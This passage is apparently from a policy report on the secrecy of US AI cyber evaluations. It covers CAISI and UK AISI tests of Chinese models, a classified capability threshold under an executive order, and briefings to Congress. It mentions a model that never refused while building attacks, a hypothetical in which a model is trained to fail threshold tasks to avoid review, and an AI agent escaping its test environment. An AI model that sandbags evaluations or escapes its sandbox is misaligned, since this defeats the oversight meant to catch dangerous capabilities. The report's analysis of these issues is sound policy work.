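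The GLM-5.2 report also shows that the government will publish information that might help an attacker. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack. Someone looking for a model to help with an attack could use that finding. Publishing it is still easy to justify, because attackers could discover the same thing in an afternoon and defenders need to know it. If an American model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can repair the safeguards before CAISI describes the weakness. That justifies delaying a report, but it does not explain never publishing one.

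### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The reports estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones by finding an earlier American model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is in CAISI (2026), and AISI's figures are in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source of estimate | Chinese model | Abilities tested | Similar American model | Gap in months |
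|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's choice | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
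| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

To combine many tests into one score, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

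The formula treats ability as a single quantity, so the estimated gap depends on which subjects the testers include and how they weight them. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 96 to 97% on three tests, compared with 96 to 100% for GPT-5.5. On a test of abstract reasoning, DeepSeek V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally. More weight on mathematics would have shortened the estimated gap.

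The choice of tests also explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's figure of eight. DeepSeek picked the tests for its own report. CAISI says it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it included some that are not public. DeepSeek V4 scored within five percentage points of Opus 4.6 on a public software test but 16 points below it on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. The model may have learned some of the public answers in training, or PortBench may be harder. Private questions can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek V4 also did poorly on CTF-Archive, which is public.

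CAISI's set of tests changed between reports. The GLM-5.2 results do not include the abstract reasoning test, on which DeepSeek V4 had one of its weaker results. Some of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six may therefore come from the change in tests, so the two figures are not reliable evidence of a trend.

CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which is about four months older, even though they used mostly different tasks. The two bodies are less independent than the two networks that measured CFC-11, because CAISI runs its tests with software that AISI developed. Still, a mistake in one body's tasks would not normally appear in the other's.

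UK AISI's larger gap comes from long attacks. In one exercise, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Small differences in reliability add up over so many steps. If a single mistake ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 98% of the time would finish in 52% of attempts (0.98³²), and one that got each step right 95% of the time would finish in 19%. Real models can retry, so the effect is smaller. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer such exercises. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

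UK AISI reports that the cyber gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since shrunk to four to seven months. AISI has not fully published the internal tests behind the earlier range, so outsiders can check the newer figures more easily than they can check whether the gap has shrunk.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no gap in months. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests the evaluators could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which has only 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious result, which the best models achieved in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American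 models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so its average understates what a determined attacker might get from it.

Counting in months can also hide large jumps. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026, but Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. A few weeks later, in August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which apparently did. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which was about four months older. The comparison is rough because scores depend on the test conditions, and CAISI's own reports give GLM-5.2 two different scores, 21.4% and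 24%.

Other testers support the finding that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test on 30 October which found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

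### What a reader in China could check

A Chinese laboratory that doubted the GLM-5.2 report could check much of it. Eight of the report's nine ability tests are public. CAISI names the version of the model it downloaded and gives the settings, test software and computing limits. It also repeated two of Z.ai's own tests and got the same results, which suggests it set up the model properly. The laboratory could not repeat PortBench or the private tests of safeguards.

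The gap between the American and Chinese scores depends equally on both, but the American scores are harder to check. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and a Chinese researcher who used them from abroad would get the public versions, with the safeguards on. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. China could compare the foreign CFC-11 measurements with its own air samples, but it has no equivalent way to test the American models that CAISI tested.

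The centre's duties may also make some readers suspicious of its results. NIST lists among those duties assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. No official of the treaty's scientific panel has a comparable duty to one country. But the centre's reports include results that favour Chinese companies. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a similar American model on five of seven tests, and that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would probably have left these results out.

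The US government and Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, both use the public test ExploitBench, and both put the best American model ahead on it. In Z.ai's results, GLM-5.3 is well behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, which scored 78.0%. This agreement concerns the cyber abilities of released models, but Chinese readers have almost no information about the models that American companies are still testing internally.

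### Closer to the White House

The centre's new name replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing *The Information*, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed the move on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

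In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials. The centre had no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

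Supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, because the centre is small and depends on other agencies for much of its expertise. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Neither news report gives an example, but one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing would now supervise some of its senior staff. If officials softened a finding about an American model, outsiders would have no published report to compare with their own tests.

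## The classified threshold and unpublished rules for new US models

Officials told CAISI to stop publishing while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in three pages of the Federal Register, calls for a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. The government has shared details of the process only with companies it chose to brief.

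### What the order says

Section 3(a) of the White House order calls for a classified method for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase may refer just to setting the threshold, but the order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model exceeds it.

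The test measures only cyber skills. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall below the threshold, although CAISI could still test it for biological risks.

Under Section 3(b), officials are to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development would be covered. If it would, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the date the company plans to give the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. If those partners then had the model for three weeks before its public release, the public would get it about seven weeks after the government did.

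Section 3(c) says nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model, but it does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two models. The order also says it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a company could not rely on section 3(c) alone to fight a restriction in court.

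According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order's voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company called Larkfield is finishing a model, Heron, which will run only on Larkfield's own computers. In the company's tests, Heron solves 60% of a set of public hacking exercises. Larkfield still can't tell whether Heron will be covered, because it doesn't know the tasks in the government's test or the threshold.

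Larkfield therefore asks whether Heron is covered. Officials run the classified test, and the NSA director decides that it is. Officials tell Larkfield the decision and as much of the assessment as they think appropriate, which could be a detailed report or a single sentence.

Larkfield then hands over the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports some of the terms. Officials want a version as close to public release as possible. The model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took "employees" to mean the company's own. If she is right, the review would also limit a company's internal use of a powerful model before release, which earlier proposals for governing AI had mostly overlooked.

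After the review, Heron goes to the trusted partners, perhaps a bank and an electricity company, and later to the public. Because the framework is voluntary, Larkfield could release Heron even if officials objected, but it would have to consider what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic.

The people affected by Heron would know very different amounts about it:

| Who | Test tasks and threshold | Heron's result | The framework | Heron's trusted partners |
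|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | What officials choose to share | At least whether Heron is covered | Yes, once briefed | Yes |
| A rival that officials briefed | What officials choose to share | No | Yes | No |
| A rival they did not brief | No | No | Leaks only | No |
| A legislator | Only in a classified briefing | Only in a classified briefing | Leaks only, as of September | Unknown |
| A foreign government | Only if Washington shares them | Only if Washington or Larkfield shares it | Leaks only | Unknown |
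| The public | No | Only what Larkfield publishes | Leaks only | Only if a partner or Larkfield names them |

Outsiders could sometimes guess that a model was covered. In late June, for example, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, and did not fully release it until 9 July. But outsiders could not tell from the delay how capable officials thought the model was, or which of its abilities worried them.

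It is also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that nobody outside the process knows whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A rival such as China knows even less. Any country can read the Montreal Protocol's limits and compare them with its own production, but Chinese officials have no American figure for how much hacking ability is too much.

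### Classified, withheld and confidential

The order requires only the testing process to be classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the threshold is classified too. The government could declassify the threshold and keep the test tasks secret.

The order does not call the framework classified, and as of 3 August the government was withholding it by choice. A White House official told Axios that day that the framework was complete. Asked about its contents, the official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

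Companies have their own secrets, such as how a model works, its weaknesses and who its customers are. The order provides for "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure terms to protect them, but does not specify whether those terms bind only the government or the companies too. If they bind the companies, Larkfield might not be free to announce that Heron had passed the threshold.

The ozone treaty also keeps some production data confidential, but the rules for reporting and combining the data are public, so readers know what is missing and why. The American process withholds both the companies' information and the rules.

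### Who saw the framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The officials told the companies that the government would not publish the framework. Semafor reported that officials also planned a public event later that month to promote it.

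Leaks soon gave a partial account of the framework. It defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks, but Axios's sources said that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also reported that open models were exempt. The framework therefore covers the models that outsiders are least able to test. It does not cover the Chinese open-weight models, on which CAISI continues to publish reports.

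### Attempts to obtain the framework

On 3 August five Democratic senators sent a letter with nine questions to six senior officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross (published by Sen. Adam Schiff's office, 2026). They asked which agencies decide, whether independent experts can take part in the testing, and how a company could contest a decision. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. One of the five was Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). He was asking how the process worked even though he can see far more classified material than most senators.

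In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. They include conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen, a consumer group (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Members of this coalition disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI, so a wish for tougher rules can't explain the request. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others accept that officials may have good reasons to withhold some portions of the framework, but say they should still disclose its standards, requirements and structure.

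Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September (Protect Democracy, 2026). The group alleges in its complaint that neither the public nor Congress had seen the rules, and that the government had not identified a law authorising them. It also argues that a normal timetable would make the documents useless, because companies release new models every few weeks or months. Officials might have reviewed several more by the time a court ruled.

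The group asked the court to order the release of the records by 30 September. It reached an agreement with the government that month and narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the reply:

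| Records | Pages | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; internal and presidential communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal and presidential communications |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security; the same information-sharing law; commercial confidentiality |

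The government said it could not release even part of any record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed the refusal. By early December 2026, the government had not published the framework, and no court ruling had been reported.

The national security claim is surprising because that exemption applies only to properly classified records, and an official had called the framework unclassified in August. The official may have been imprecise, part of the document may be classified, or someone may have classified it later. The classification rules allow an agency to classify a document after receiving a request for it, but a senior official must direct this for each document individually. If the companies saw the same text on 4 August, either everyone present had a clearance or the text was not yet classified.

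The claim to protect internal communications also has weaknesses. This exemption covers documents that stay within the government, but officials had gone through the framework with outside companies. It protects advice given before a decision, and courts have long held that it does not protect the rules an agency then applies. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents. Even so, in 2013 a federal judge ordered the government to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid and criticised the idea of governing by "secret law".

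That precedent won't settle this case, because judges usually defer to agencies on national security. But a judge can read the seven pages in private and order the release of any that officials have no good reason to withhold.

### The case for classifying the tests

Officials have said little in public to defend the secrecy. On 1 October Cairncross warned that once the government becomes directly involved in an industry, it tends to "adjust the dials directly" (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). This is an argument against binding regulation and does not explain why voluntary rules should be secret. There is still a strong case for classifying the tests.

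The NSA both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones. A realistic test of an AI model's hacking ability would draw on what the agency has learned from both jobs, including methods its targets don't know about and unrepaired flaws. If the NSA published a task built around one of those flaws, criminals could exploit the flaw the same day. Even a list of topics would be revealing. Several tasks about one make of power-station controller would suggest that the agency thinks that make is vulnerable, and the absence of tasks about another might suggest that the agency has not examined it.

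Publishing test results before a model is released creates a separate danger. If officials announced that Heron could break into hardened company networks on its own, a foreign intelligence service would learn that it was worth stealing while the only copies were still on a few computers. If they announced that Heron could attack a particular product, criminals would learn of a weakness before the manufacturer had fixed it.

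Secrecy also keeps the test accurate. A company may want its model to score below the threshold to avoid a month's delay. If a test has 100 tasks and the threshold is 50, a model with a 55% chance of solving each task has only about a 13% chance of scoring below it. But a company that had the tasks could test ten slightly different versions of the model and submit the one with the lowest score. If the versions' results were independent, the chance that at least one scored below 50 would be about 76% (1 − 0.865¹⁰). Real versions of a model resemble each other, so the actual chance would be lower, but the company could raise it by training the model to fail those particular tasks.

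Officials also can't take back a dangerous detail once they publish it, whereas they can still release a result they have kept secret for too long. Waiting may therefore look safer when they are unsure. Meanwhile, Larkfield's customers have to decide whether to rely on Heron, and legislators have to decide whether voluntary reviews are enough. A result released two years later is of little use to either group.

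### How much secrecy each part needs

These arguments are strongest for the tasks, which the main critics do not ask for. Protect Democracy states in its complaint that it is not seeking the classified tests or thresholds.

But classifying the tasks prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. It took an international panel to show that NASA had wrongly corrected its satellite ozone data. The classified test could have an equally basic fault, such as an answer that models can find without doing any hacking, and only people with clearances could discover it. Letting cleared experts from outside the government examine the test would help. The five senators asked whether the government allows this.

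The arguments for secrecy mostly justify a delay in publishing test results. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days, to allow time for a repair. Officials could do the same with test results. The order created a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. Once companies have repaired the flaws and the model is on sale, attackers would learn little from a short summary of its abilities.

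Whether the threshold should be secret is less clear. A company that could estimate it from other models' public scores might hold its next model just below it. But secret tasks make this hard to do precisely, because public tests only roughly predict the classified score. The government could also describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to take over a well-defended network without human help. Companies and other governments would then know what it considers dangerous without seeing the tasks.

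The United States has used a public threshold before. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, all of them active, and 20 trillion tokens:

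6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

A company could do this calculation before training began, and a foreign government could apply the same limit at home. But the limit measures the effort that went into a model, and a smaller model may be better at hacking. A secret test of what models can do should be a better guide to danger, but outsiders can't predict or check its result.

The case for hiding the rules themselves is the weakest, though some details do need protection. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive information about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers, so it makes sense not to publish where the government stores the models or how it guards them. Publishing the names of trusted partners might also help attackers by showing which companies hold unreleased models.

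But neither reason applies to how long the review takes, who is responsible for it or how to challenge a decision. The order has already made some of the process public. Officials could have published the framework and put its sensitive parts in a classified annex, as the classification rules recommend.

Officials could publish the framework and still revise it often, even if unpublished rules are easier to change and the rapid advance of AI calls for flexibility. NOAA published the detailed timetable for the 2026 ozone assessment, and the panel could still have changed it. Informal rules can also be harder on the companies subject to them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish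 "baffling".

### Do secret rules favour large companies?

Critics also argue that secrecy helps companies that are already ahead. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies have read the rules, while officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has not seen the framework may not know how to prepare a model for review, or whether to take part. Nolan reported that smaller firms fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

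A secret threshold could add to the advantage. Each time a company submits a model, it learns whether that model was above or below the threshold. After several submissions it would know roughly where the threshold is, while a newcomer would have to guess.

However, some smaller companies attended the August meeting, and a White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" firms than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The review also mainly burdens the leading developers, since developers of open or less advanced models appear to be exempt. CAISI estimated a four-month lead over GLM-5.2 in cyber skills, and a 30-day delay would use up about a quarter of it.

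The choice of trusted partners is harder to defend against the charge of favouritism. According to Bot Mutiny's description of the government's index, officials drew the partners from confidential customer lists. A hospital or bank that was not already a customer of a leading AI company may therefore have been less likely to get early help with its defences. Officials may have corrected for this, but they have not published the criteria or the names. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about industry influence on the framework.

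The five senators who wrote in August were more concerned about foreign competition. They argued that customers who can't predict when Washington will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one. As evidence, they cited a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its models. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. But the worry is reasonable, because a German hospital that builds its systems on an American model has to trust a process whose rules it cannot read.

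The senators want Congress to replace the framework with a public law. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have a civilian-led body oversee frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, argued that this work should happen where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus" (quoted by Nolan).

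## Classified intelligence and closed briefings for legislators

Members of Congress can learn about classified AI tests by asking officials for a briefing. They have good reason to ask, because by early December 2026 they had three serious bills on frontier models to consider, one still a draft, and all three would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A briefing can give legislators facts the public does not have, but they have few ways to check what they hear.

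### What a legislator can do with a classified briefing

Senators and representatives do not need a security clearance, because their office entitles them to see classified information. The executive branch still decides what to show them, and it shares some matters only with party leaders and the heads of the intelligence committees. Aides do need a clearance, and few in a senator's own office have one at the highest level. Officials often brief the whole Senate without aides present, in a guarded room beneath the Capitol where senators leave their phones and usually their notes at the door.

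After a classified briefing, a senator can give a general impression of it or ask officials to declassify a particular fact. Repeating the details is riskier, because the Senate can punish or even expel a member who reveals secrets. The Constitution does protect members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, which is why Senator Mike Gravel could read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. A 1976 resolution, which senators have hardly ever tried to use, lets the Senate Intelligence Committee vote to publish classified information and lets the full Senate settle the matter if the president objects.

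In 2011 Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He could not say what the interpretation was. Most people found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records.

Technical claims are especially hard to check under these rules. Suppose officials tell a senator that Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, broke into eight of ten test networks. She needs to know the test conditions to judge how worrying that is. A university computer scientist could tell her beforehand what to ask, but she can't share the answers with him afterward or ask a rival laboratory whether its tests had similar results.

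Senators could not easily try the technology themselves. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices had chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate.

### The briefings on AI

The Senate held its first classified briefing on AI for all members in July 2023. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, were among the speakers. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, convened nine forums that year with executives, academics, and labour and civil rights groups. He and three other senators later published a policy roadmap, but readers can't tell how much of it came from the classified briefing.

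Companies hold private briefings too. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, planned to brief officials and lawmakers on the company's next models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, reported that Altman was also due to see Mark Warner, days after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment. Neither report describes the meetings as classified. If the meetings were unclassified, the participants could have published what Altman told them.

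Altman had a stake in how these meetings went, because officials were finishing the rules for reviewing models like his. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had lobbied in Washington the week before for his own plan for a regulator. Both men knew far more about their models than the people they met. Legislators soon had another source on at least the escaped agent, because the evaluator METR published an independent investigation in August.

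In September 2026 Schumer, now the Democratic leader, called for a classified briefing for all senators. FingerLakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) lists the three subjects he wanted it to cover: how the administration tests frontier models before release, how it keeps advanced chips and other technology from China, and how it would defend hospitals, power grids and election systems against AI-enabled attacks. His statement did not propose a date for the briefing or name the officials he wanted to hear from. By early December there was no public sign that the briefing had taken place.

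Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing by outside experts. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that it would be bipartisan and would cover the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. Senators could check what they heard by calling other experts the next day. However, a briefing on "extraordinary dangers" was unlikely to include anyone who thought the dangers were small.

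A new AI safety caucus in the House of Representatives may hear from a better mix of sources. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus's 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, plan to hear from developers, independent experts and officials. An expert who hears a company's claim can object to it immediately, provided the evidence isn't classified.

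Open hearings let people outside the room join in, as they did with ozone in 1986. When Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, testified in the Senate in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on a claim he had made to *Bloomberg* about counting the chips Nvidia shipped to one customer. Anyone could compare his testimony with the earlier claim. Public evidence can also prompt a hearing. The incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee began preparing hearings after government watchdogs got the four most-used AI platforms to draft proposals for a terrorist attack, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

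### What US intelligence agencies have published about AI

The law requires US intelligence agencies to report on worldwide threats every year, and they publish an unclassified version. The *Annual Threat Assessment* from the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), published in March, has about a page on AI. The agencies call China the most capable competitor and write that it aims to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. They report that armed forces have used AI to help choose targets in recent conflicts, and consider it essential that humans keep control of the machines.

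The section shows almost no reasoning. It cites no sources, gives no levels of confidence and mentions no disagreement between agencies. Readers can easily check some of its claims elsewhere (China published its 2030 goal in 2017), but they can't tell from the section which claims rest on public documents and which on secret intelligence. Other parts of the report are more informative. For example, the agencies estimate that al-Qaeda "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members, and they attribute their figures on drug deaths to US health data.

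The assessment also contains little about the use of AI in cyber operations, a danger that the government now tests for in secret. The AI section mentions in half a sentence that AI could influence cyber operations, and the section on cyber threats does not mention AI. This may be partly because the agencies used information available up to 14 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

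Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, was more specific when she presented the report to the Senate. She described an extortion operation the previous August that used "an AI tool" against governments, health services and religious institutions, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Her description closely matches a case that Anthropic made public that month. If it was the same case, the most concrete example of AI misuse in the agencies' public testimony came from a company's published report.

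Defense One also compared the assessment with earlier editions. In 2024 the agencies warned that authoritarian governments might use AI to create fake content and repress their critics abroad, and officials told senators that AI could help foreign powers interfere in elections. The 2026 edition has no meaningful discussion of disinformation or election interference, and it does not explain the change. The agencies may now think these dangers are smaller, or they may have avoided a subject that the administration dislikes.

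Critics wanted more detail on other threats too. An article in The National Interest (2026) praised the report's overall treatment of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on specific current operations. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defends the caution and calls such complaints almost an annual ritual. Foreign governments also read the report, so the agencies have reason to leave out anything that would reveal sources. But a confidence level or a note that one agency disagreed would reveal much less than the evidence itself. The foreword offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting".

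### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

The secrecy around AI is too recent to judge by its results, but an older case shows what can happen when legislators get a classified assessment and the public gets an edited one. In October 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise a war, the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. On 4 October the CIA published an unclassified paper on the same subject, which *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) described as the public's only look at the intelligence. The following week, both houses voted to authorise the war.

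Agencies usually take months to write such an estimate. Four senators asked for this one between 9 and 17 September, and the agencies approved it on 1 October. Analysts had one day-long meeting to settle their differences, and nobody sent the draft to outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which oversaw the work, later said that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

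The public paper looked like a summary of the estimate, but officials had ordered it in May. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft from July, two months before any senator asked for the estimate. The authors then revised the paper to follow the estimate's main judgements, but left out many of the qualifications. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) sets the two texts side by side. These are the main differences:

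| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies link them to a nuclear programme; the Energy Department thinks they probably are not part of it | Most "specialists" link them to a nuclear programme; "some" disagree |
| A nuclear weapon within the decade | Probable; the State Department disagrees | Probable; no dissent |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
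| Biological weapons | "We judge" that all key parts of the programme are active | All key parts are active |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; the Air Force disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for biological weapons |
| Biological attack on the United States | Possible if the regime feared for its survival, or for revenge | Possible; no conditions given |

One official defended leaving out the words "we judge" by saying that readers would know a section called "key judgments" contained judgments. That is a fair point about the heading, but it does not explain why the dissents and the admission about the stockpile were also missing.

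### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had been trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind needed for a bomb. Energy Department experts thought they were for artillery rockets. Barstow, Broad and Gerth (2004) recount in *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* that in September, before the estimate existed, Vice President Dick Cheney called the tubes "irrefutable evidence" of a nuclear programme.

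The tubes Iraq wanted had the same dimensions as those it had declared to UN inspectors in 1996 as rocket parts. The committee's report compares these with a centrifuge rotor designed by the engineer Gernot Zippe:

| | Iraqi rocket tube | Closest Zippe rotor |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 1 mm |

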